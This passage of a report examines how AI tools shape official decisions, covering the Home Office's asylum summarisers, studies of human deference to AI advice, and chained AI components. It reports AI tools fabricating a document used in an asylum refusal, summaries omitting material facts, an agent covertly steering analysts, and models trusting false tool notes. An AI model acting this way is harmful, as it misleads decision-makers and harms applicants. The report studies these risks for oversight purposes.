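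This conclusion is limited for ACS because technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. Caseworkers decided the cases whose summaries were removed in the usual way. The quality check therefore tested what happens when caseworkers read summaries that a specialist has already approved. It could not test what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, which is the main thing to know before using the tool without the specialists.

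The pilots were also small. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions the assessors examined, but even if they had examined every logged ACS case, and nine in ten decisions were sound without the tool, the evaluation would probably have missed a real drop of five percentage points in the share of sound decisions. The Home Office acknowledges that the pilots were too small to test fully whether effects differed between groups, and it recommended a larger evaluation after the rollout.

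Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, 77% said ACS helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in its summaries. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is only partly reassuring, because a caseworker can't easily tell whether she would have decided differently after reading something the summary left out.

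The Home Office tested the tools in different units, so the published results contain no comparison for caseworkers who had both, although that has been the normal situation since April 2026. An applicant might mention only once, on page 31, that she belongs to a small religious minority, and the summary might leave this out. If the caseworker then asked APS about the general risk to women in her country, the answer could be accurate and a test of APS alone would count it as correct, but nobody would have looked up the risk she faces as a member of that minority.

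The caseworker would have had a better chance of noticing what was missing if she had used only one of the tools. If she had read the transcript closely, she would have known what to search for. If she had read the whole country note, she might have found a section on the minority and checked the transcript again. A careful reader can use either source to spot gaps in the other, but this is harder when AI tools condense both. How often this happens is unknown, and the pilots could not have measured it.

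Information can also get lost before either tool is used, for instance when an interpreter translates an interview. APS adds another risk because it writes new text about the country notes. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, warn that APS can misquote, over-generalise or distort nuanced information. The data processing inequality applies at each of these steps.

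### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

In March 2026 the campaigners published a joint legal opinion they had commissioned, the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The lawyers thought the use of AI in asylum cases could be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, provided there were proper safeguards and a human really made the decision. They objected that the safeguards seemed to be missing.

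British law requires caseworkers to consider all the material facts. The lawyers saw a significant risk that a decision would be unlawful if the caseworker relied on summaries at the expense of the evidence and the summaries left out something relevant. They also thought the Home Office had a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy properly. They thought fairness required it to tell applicants about the tools and show them the output, and that failing to tell them was probably unlawful. Without adequate safeguards against overlooked facts, including a robust appeals process, the assessment would be unlikely to be rigorous enough under Article 3 of the Convention, which forbids sending people back to face torture.

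The opinion is an argument written for a campaigning client, and no court has to accept it. It also seems to get some details wrong. The lawyers thought the quality check compared how often each group of caseworkers reached the same outcome, but the Home Office describes it as a record of quality assessments. They also assumed that APS gives no source references, although pilot users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. But their main complaint about the quality check doesn't depend on either point. They wanted the Home Office to measure whether the tools pick up the material facts, which a comparison of finished decisions doesn't do directly.

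The Home Office responds that the tools don't decide anything. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first (*Asylum*, 2026). If caseworkers always do this thoroughly, the inequality from information theory is not a problem, because they have the full transcript as well as the summary. Omissions would matter only if the summary affected how they read the transcript.

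The lawyers questioned how the tool could save time if caseworkers had to read everything carefully to confirm the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, adds that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts. This was a 32% reduction, so caseworkers took about 72 minutes without the tool and about 49 with it.

This suggests that caseworkers skipped pages but doesn't prove it. People often read faster when they know what a text is about, and a caseworker who returns to a case after several weeks might need the summary only to refresh her memory. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages of the transcript caseworkers open and for how long. It already asks, in regular checks, whether caseworkers considered all the documents, but a caseworker who glanced at 50 pages and one who studied them could both answer yes.

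### Results since the rollout

Specialists no longer check every summary. In October 2026 the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that the Home Office had checked 0.3% of the summaries that ACS produced between April and July. According to Illingworth, who drew on freedom of information responses, specialists looked at 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. They then reviewed 56 that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed the second review. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of about 15%, still higher than the pilot's 9%.

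The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the marking has changed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to reject a summary. Under the new form, a summary fails if the specialist judges it useless for understanding the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary omitted the most important facts from the interview, but according to Illingworth, a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. If so, the published failure rate could miss summaries that leave out important facts, which are the ones a caseworker is least able to recognise as faulty.

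Illingworth estimates that the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in the first four months. If that is right and the checked summaries were typical, between 10,000 and 15,000 would have failed. In the same period, caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for problems. People rarely report software faults, so caseworkers may have noticed more. But so few reports are a poor sign for any plan that relies on caseworkers to catch the errors.

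A failed summary doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. A caseworker who reads the transcript properly may correct the mistake without thinking about it, and many mistakes will concern details that don't affect the claim. Nobody has published an estimate of how many outcomes these mistakes changed.

British authorities refused asylum to a woman and child from Morocco on the basis of a document that an AI tool had made up, according to a Guardian story relayed by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) in July. The agency's report doesn't establish that the tool was ACS or APS, so the case can't count as evidence against either. The case does suggest that requiring a person to make the decision won't always prevent a fabricated source from affecting it.

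The arguments in the legal opinion have so far been raised mainly in parliamentary questions and information requests. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool "were varied". The Home Office repeated that its caseworkers make the decisions and said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

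Applicants who are refused can usually appeal to a judge, which is a real safeguard because their lawyers can point to evidence the caseworker overlooked. The lawyers can't point to errors in the AI summary, though, because the Home Office doesn't show it to them or tell them it exists. Judges may also be using AI summaries. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have received training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which can outline and summarise cases. If the caseworker and the judge both work partly from AI summaries, both summaries could omit a fact that is easy to miss in the transcript, although the applicant's lawyer can still raise it at a hearing.

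### Links to the source text

The simplest safeguard is to link each statement in a summary to the relevant page of the transcript. The designers of ACS deliberately left these links out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to find the passages themselves.

Links to the source work well against invented content and changes of tone. A caseworker who reads that an applicant "was never threatened" can open page 12 and see that he said only that he was never threatened *at work*. Links do much less about omissions, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no link. They could even make the problem worse if a page full of references makes the reader think someone has checked everything.

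The legal opinion proposes an index instead. ACS could, for example, list the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture, and the caseworker would read them in the applicant's own words. The original wording matters in asylum cases because caseworkers have to judge whether an account is believable. The law lecturer Johari points out that a generative model produces coherent prose even when the testimony is not coherent. That could hide a contradiction that counts against an applicant, or the confusion of someone who is traumatised and telling the truth. An index can still omit a paragraph, but the caseworker gets the original wording of everything it lists.

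Other measures address omissions more directly. Alessa and colleagues tested a method that splits a text into three parts and summarises each separately, so that the middle gets as much space as the beginning. None of the 18 methods they tried, including this one, worked for every model and situation. The Home Office could also show the summary to the applicant before deciding, as the lawyers suggest. The applicant is the person most likely to notice what is missing, although someone who doesn't speak English or have a lawyer might need a lot of help.

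The Home Office could also measure omissions without involving applicants. A specialist would read a randomly chosen transcript, write down the facts that matter to the claim, and only then check how many of them the summary contains. The order matters because someone who reads the summary first may overlook the facts it omits. At 72 minutes per transcript, checking 203 cases would take about 244 hours. By the Home Office's figures, ACS would have saved nearly 27,000 hours on 70,000 cases, so the audit would use less than 1% of the time saved.

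## Recommendations and scores: how often people follow them

At the invented company, the manager now has 30 profiles and a list of the recommender's top 10 candidates. She may hire any of the 30. The list's influence depends on how often she would have chosen the same people without it, and on what she does when it is wrong.

### Three measures of deference

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that the decider rejects. It is easy to calculate because most software already records both the recommendation and the decision.

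For scores and other numbers, researchers often use the *weight of advice*. A person makes a first estimate *I*, sees the advice *A* and settles on a final estimate *F*:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*)

If the manager would give a candidate 60 points but settles on 70 after seeing the tool's score of 80, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the tool and 1 if she adopts its score. The formula fails when her first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which British-style general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway makes sense if the advice is independent of the first estimate and about as good.

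The third measure is the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one. It comes closest to measuring automation bias, since the person had the right answer before seeing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI tool's estimates. The experts did better overall with the tool, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%.

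The share of all cases in which people switch from a right answer to a wrong one can understate how often they give in to wrong advice, because a harmful switch is only possible when the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. If that happens in 10 of 100 cases and the person switches in 5 of them, she has switched in 5% of all cases but in half of the cases where a harmful switch was possible.

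### What a low override rate can mean

Under a scheme the Polish government has since dropped, a computer program assigned each unemployed person a profile that affected what help they could get. Clerks in job centres rarely changed these profiles. A high rate of agreement alone can't show whether the clerks accepted the profiles without checking them or the profiles were mostly right.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Staff in the first study every case and reject exactly those 50. Staff in the second reject 50 at random, so they catch two or three of the wrong ones and reject about 47 good ones. Both offices have an override rate of 5%.

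One way to tell them apart is to plant some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the staff reject. Another is to have a comparison group decide the same cases without the tool. If clerks working alone would choose the tool's profile 70% of the time and clerks who see it choose it 99% of the time, the tool is changing a lot of decisions, for better or worse. The tool's influence can also matter legally, since the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores depended on how strongly lenders draw on a score.

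A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better oversight either. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and saw an AI tool's guess about whether each person was a teacher or a professor. When the tool's explanation highlighted words related to gender, such as "she", people overrode the guess 4.5 percentage points more often than when it highlighted words related to the job. They reasonably suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

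### Biased and wrong recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far biased recommendations change hiring choices. The researchers gave 528 people in the United States a job description and five invented résumés, and asked them to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes before the résumés disappeared. They made four such selections, the first without AI recommendations and the other three with simulated ones.

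Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate picked more candidates from one group than from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked more white candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
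| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

When the tool's bias was moderate, about the level Wilson and colleagues had measured in real language models, people favoured white candidates about as often as the tool did. They slightly resisted extreme bias.

The participants may have been deciding reasonably. When four candidates are equally good, the employer loses nothing if someone with four minutes to choose uses the list to break the tie. The harm appears only when many people break their ties with the same list, so an auditor who looked at one participant's choices would see three qualified candidates and no mistake. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, although those with hiring experience did not seem to behave differently.

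The results also bear on *selective adherence*, the idea that people follow advice mainly when it fits their stereotypes. If so, recommending only white candidates should have had more effect for high-status jobs, and recommending only non-white candidates more effect for low-status ones. Compared with no recommendations, the all-white list raised the chance of a mostly white choice by 41 points for high-status jobs and 43 for low-status jobs. The all-non-white list lowered it by 40 points for high-status jobs and 28 for low-status jobs. So people followed recommendations that went against the stereotype at least as readily as those that fit it. This is one experiment with obvious racial cues, and officials judging real claimants might behave differently.

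Wrong recommendations are easier to identify in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and checking its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

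Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time and the second group's 76.1%. If the whole difference in top-diagnosis accuracy came from the three altered cases, the second group still got about 62% of those right, but the bad advice led to nearly three more wrong diagnoses in every ten.

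Part of this loss comes from not receiving correct advice, rather than from automation bias. The trial had no group working without AI, so it compared wrong advice with advice that was usually right. A physician who ignored a bad recommendation would still do worse on a hard case than a colleague who had received the correct answer. The trial does show that a 20-hour course, with plenty of time and no obligation to use the tool, was not enough to make the AI's errors harmless.

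### Recommendations that come with reasons

People often suggest explanations as a remedy, on the theory that reviewers who see the reasons will spot the bad ones. Lane and her colleagues tested this on real submissions to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 experts and 156 less specialised screeners decided which of 48 global health proposals should pass to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

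In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its rejections. This comparison accounts for the fact that screeners working alone would often have agreed with the AI by coincidence. Screeners with AI were also 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those working alone. In an earlier version of the research, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria if it gave reasons.

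The versions differ on whether recommendations with explanations improved decisions. In 2025 Lane and colleagues reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without explanations, made better decisions than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. In both versions, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI but did not lead to better decisions than bare recommendations. Better decisions were those closer to an expert panel's verdict, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have worked.

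Explanations increased agreement with rejections in particular. This matters more in a pipeline than in a single decision, because later steps can't recover a strong proposal that a screener wrongly rejected.

Other experiments had more favorable results for explanations but did not show that they help people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have helped by making people more willing to accept good advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, although they accepted about as many recommendations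 as before.

### When people follow too little

There is good evidence that people also reject advice they should take. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had people classify statements as true or false with the help of an AI tool's probability estimates. The estimates were *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the statements the tool rated 90% likely to be true were true.

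Let *x* be the tool's probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. Someone who followed the tool would answer "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, and would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). If *V*(*x*) is lower than that, people would have done better by following the tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that *V*(*x*) was significantly lower whenever the tool was confident.

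The participants gave the tool's estimates about the right weight but put too much weight on their own impressions. The tool also made them try a little less hard, though this had only a small effect on accuracy. The best arrangement was to let the tool decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the tool's estimates helped significantly when they had to make every decision, but added almost nothing when they decided only the remaining cases.

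This experiment used GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than AI alone. Checking facts against a database of known answers is a task that favours AI, and it involves no one with a right to a hearing. Still, if people overrode AI more often, most of their overrides might be mistakes.

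This finding is compatible with the experiments on bad advice, because the same person can both reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer rejects 20 recommendations without being able to tell good from bad. On average, she will reject 18 good recommendations and 2 bad ones. She will then be right in 74 cases, compared with 90 if she had always agreed, and she will still have accepted 8 of the tool's 10 errors. A researcher could cite her as an example of either *algorithm aversion*, an unjustified reluctance to use algorithms, or automation bias. Asking her to trust the tool more or less would reduce one problem but worsen the other, so she needs a way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

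Seeing a tool make mistakes can make people reluctant to rely on it, even when it outperforms people overall. This is called algorithm aversion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite earlier research showing the effect but did not find it themselves. They had 2,784 people check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the other seven.

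Experts with enough information can do much better than the reviewer in the example. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose from a grid of treatments combining different amounts of fluid with different doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five specialists had rated every option beforehand.

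Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. The poor advice therefore did no measurable harm, and it may have helped.

The physicians chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen the recommendation, and the increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or bad. When it was bad, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away on the grid, and these choices were usually much better than ones further off. An override rate counts these nearby choices as rejections. By that measure the physicians rejected the advice about 73% of the time, which hides much of its influence.

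Giving physicians more freedom did not improve their decisions. Those who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. Some physicians complained that conflicting options were frustrating. A single recommendation may be easier to challenge than a list of options, provided that the person knows the case well enough.

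### Effort, time and incentives

The software usually makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Beck and colleagues measured the effect by requiring half their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also changed fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was therefore no worse (68%, compared with 66% in the other group, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment). An agency that makes officials write a justification for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides, but not necessarily worse decisions.

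The kind of error made a much bigger difference. People caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. A test with planted mistakes can therefore make reviewers look good or bad, depending on which mistakes the tester plants. In a benefits office, the errors that matter are more likely to involve the rules than typing.

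People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the top 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the amount was too small or participants were already trying their best.

Incentives did reduce reliance on AI in a different setting. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using hard questions designed so that the AI's answer would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that with access to AI, the share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed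 the AI less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

The questions were designed to trap people, so the accuracy figures don't measure accuracy in ordinary use. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for official decisions, where the equivalent is asking for another document or calling the applicant back for an interview. An override rate would not detect this, because an official who stops gathering information sooner hasn't rejected any recommendation.

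*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a similar change even when accuracy stayed the same. In its experiment with 290 people, those who received recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a conclusion, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Equal accuracy can hide this change if the mix of errors shifts. For example, an office that wrongly refuses five claims and wrongly pays five makes as many mistakes as one that wrongly refuses nine and wrongly pays one, but claimants fare worse at the second.

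Time pressure has less consistent effects. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time pathologists had for half of the tumour images. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied on the AI more and their harmful switches took them further from the truth, but they did not switch more often. Earlier studies had mixed results, and some found that people rely on automation less when they are rushed. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

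Researchers know much less about the kind of accountability officials face at work, where a mistake can lead to an appeal or a disciplinary hearing. One physician in the sepsis experiment reported thinking harder with the AI because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". But accountability could also encourage deference, because officials can blame the tool for a mistake if they followed it, but not if they overrode it.

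### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another common safeguard is to make people record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. They then have to look at the case properly, without the recommendation influencing how they read it. The employer also gets a record of what they decided before and after seeing the recommendation, from which it can calculate how often people switch from a right decision to a wrong one.

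Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, used this procedure with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants decided whether to hire each candidate, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision, earning money for correct answers at both stages. For the first 20 candidates, they had the same two ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the next 20, they also had a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have the personality rating.

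People did use their extra knowledge. Among those who saw no AI reasoning, agreement with the AI fell from 88.7% to 77.3%, and accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points. Those who saw the AI's reasoning at length still agreed with it 81.7% of the time in the second half, and their accuracy rose by only 15.0 points. Although they had already made up their minds and knew they were better informed than the AI, some of them gave up the right answer after reading a plausible argument.

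The loss was about three points, so the safeguard did not break down. The experiment can't show how much the safeguard helped, because everyone decided before seeing the advice and no comparison group saw it straight away. The results show most clearly that advice can still sway people who have already decided.

The procedure also takes time, and people usually use the tool to save time. It only produces an independent opinion if the person has independent information. The manager at the invented company could write down her five favourites before opening the recommender's list, but she would choose them from 30 profiles that the summariser wrote. If the summariser had turned "careful, if sometimes slow" into "struggles with deadlines", her initial choices would already reflect the mistake.

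### When several outputs reach the same person

Nearly all of these experiments tested one recommendation and let participants see the original evidence. Beck's participants had the company's table on the same screen as the AI's figure, Wilson's had the résumés, and the sepsis physicians had a description of the patient. People would probably catch fewer errors in a pipeline where they mostly read the output of other tools.

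Using several tools could make errors easier to notice if their outputs conflict. A manager who reads a glowing profile of someone the recommender left out has a reason to open the file. But tools that work from the same material will often agree for that reason alone. Suppose the answer scorer wrongly gives a candidate a low mark, the summariser mentions it in the profile and the recommender leaves her off the list. The manager sees a lukewarm profile and a negative recommendation, which look like two separate reasons to reject her, but both come from the same wrong mark. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found that people treat repeated evidence as an independent second opinion, and that this can make joint decisions worse.

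Splitting an AI's advice into parts may not help people override its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people were less likely to override the AI's wrong advice when it gave separate advice on each type of data than when it gave a single overall recommendation.

Experiments that vary both an AI summary and an AI recommendation seem to be rare. The MIT Solve experiment comes fairly close, because screeners could use GPT-4's rationale to decide what to notice about a proposal as well as how to judge it, but they could still read the proposal. A direct test would need four groups of people deciding the same cases, with either the full file or a summary, and with or without a recommendation. If the group with both a summary and a recommendation caught far fewer errors than the other groups' results would predict, the tools would have a combined effect that testing each one separately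 would miss.

The best evidence on a series of choices comes from the trial with the 86% result, in which AI agents covertly favoured one option. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis required four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would argue for on each decision and on the final recommendation, and the agent had to argue honestly.

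Because of the coin flip, analysts would have matched the agent half the time without any influence, so the baseline for the 86% figure is 50%. Reversing the agent's preference changed the chance that an analyst chose a given option by 72 percentage points, which is very close to what individual influence measures. Even when analysts had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised their rate of switching by 53 points, which is another reason not to expect too much from having analysts decide first.

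The agent had much less effect when it argued directly for a final recommendation. Its preference shifted the result by 17 points, which could be chance in a group of this size. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysts had largely settled the outcome before they reached the final recommendation, so someone who audited only that step would have concluded that the agent's influence was modest.

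This result is exploratory and comes from 50 people. One agent made all the suggestions, so the result can't show what happens when separate tools influence separate steps. Both options were always defensible, so the analysts weren't making errors by agreeing. But they didn't seem to notice how much they had agreed. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

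## How AI components rely on one another's outputs

In many pipelines, one AI tool's output goes first to another AI tool. Suppose the recommender at the invented company reads the 30 profiles but not the files they summarise. Any mistake it carries over from the summariser will then reach the manager as part of a recommendation.

### What one component passes to the next

A filter passes on a label such as "meets the requirements", a scorer passes on a number, a summariser passes on text, and a search assistant passes on an answer with a few retrieved passages. Each output gives the component's result but usually omits its confidence, where in the file a claim came from and which alternatives were close.

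An interview scorer might give a 70 to an applicant who was plainly average, or to one whose answers it could have rated 50 or 90 depending on how it read them. The next tool receives a 70 in both cases. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for what happens when a fragile decision arrives in a tidy format and the next component relies on it more than it should. A completed database field, for instance, looks as if somebody has checked it.

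The same thing can happen to a single phrase in the hiring pipeline. A candidate's file shows that she left one job in 2021 and started the next in 2022, without giving the months. She could have been out of work for a weekend or for almost two years. The summariser writes "possible employment gap", which is accurate. The recommender can return only a yes or no and a short reason, so it returns "No: employment gap", which the manager reads as a reason for rejection.

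Suppose ten candidates in a year have files like this, and only six had a gap. The manager sees the same reason for all ten. She could ask each candidate for the months, but the previous step removed the word that would have prompted her to ask.

Language models can drop qualifiers even in a single step. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared scientific abstracts with 4,300 AI summaries of them and found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries.

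The obvious remedy is to give later models a signal of how uncertain the earlier step was. When Shi and colleagues did this, every model they tested became less overconfident. They don't think a single confidence score is enough, because "60% sure" doesn't indicate whether the recommender should reread the file or ask the candidate. They would rather pass on part of the first model's internal state, though a manager couldn't read that, and tools from different vendors might not be able to exchange it. A simpler step would be to let the recommender answer "unclear, ask for the months".

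### Whether models check what a tool tells them

Losing the word "possible" would do little harm if the next component rechecked the evidence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models go back to the evidence when they review computer code. The models had to decide whether short C or C++ functions contained a security flaw. Each function came in two versions, one with the flaw and one after programmers had fixed it. The models usually also received notes from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it.

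The researchers kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were true, some were *false assurances* that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, and some were *false alarms* that a fixed function lacked a check it had. A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function. For example, one false assurance placed a number check on line 12, which only ended the function. The experiment covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

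True notes barely helped, but false assurances substantially lowered detection. DeepSeek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up, four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. With DeepSeek-chat, they raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which was there.

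DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances, so the main problem was that it didn't check the false assurances when answering. The pattern was common, but one model, Qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

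The researchers then tried to make the models more careful. The table shows how much several changes improved DeepSeek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained false assurances. The results come from different samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | 18 at first, 8 on new functions |
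| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | 11 |
| Print the cited line of code beside the note | None |
| Have the model decide before it sees the notes | 5 |
| Check every note in a separate step and remove the refuted ones | 6 |
| Check every note in a separate step and list the refuted ones as contradicted | 12 |

Only the last gain held up in a test that the researchers had specified in advance. For Qwen-plus, that gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. In the third row, the model didn't use the contradicting line even though it was right beside the false note, which suggests that links to the source text may not protect a pipeline.

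It is uncertain how far these results apply to decisions about people. The finding that a model can accept a tool's claim without checking it against the available evidence probably carries over. The asymmetry is harder to transfer, because every false assurance in the experiment was both good news and a claim that something existed. The results therefore can't show whether models mainly check claims that something is missing or mainly check bad news. In hiring, a tool might report that a candidate was dismissed for misconduct, which is bad news about something that exists. Models will accept that report if they mainly check for missing things, but will check it if they mainly question bad news.

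The models in the experiment could also read the whole function, whereas the recommender has only the profiles. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so their results don't measure how often real tools make false claims.

### Whether errors grow along a chain

An error that gets past one component may grow, shrink or disappear in later steps. To find out whether a chain makes errors worse, researchers compare it with a single model doing the same task.

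In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of AI agents on tasks including web research, financial analysis and programming, with equal computing budgets. Single agents completed 46.6% of the tasks on average. Groups whose agents worked separately, with nothing comparing their answers, completed 37.0%. Groups with a coordinating agent that cross-checked the others' work completed 46.3%, and groups whose agents debated one another completed 47.7%.

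Results for individual tasks varied widely around the averages. With a coordinator, success in financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, because different agents could research different parts of the question. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, success fell from 57% to 28%. Each step in a hiring pipeline also depends on earlier ones, although the game is a poor model of hiring in most other ways.

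Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but multi-agent systems failed tasks, on average, no more than about 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Some chains of agents reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had each agent refine the previous agent's answer. Over three agents, a score for unsupported and false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, with small losses in factual consistency and quality.

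Other chains turn a slight preference into a strong one. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) asked chains of four agents which of three people should get priority, for example for a visa or an organ transplant. Each agent gave every person a probability and passed its reasoning on. The probabilities became more unequal from one agent to the next, as they would in a shift from 60%, 20% and 20% to 70%, 20% and 10%. An agent assigned to re-evaluate the others' work sometimes reversed this trend, but only briefly.

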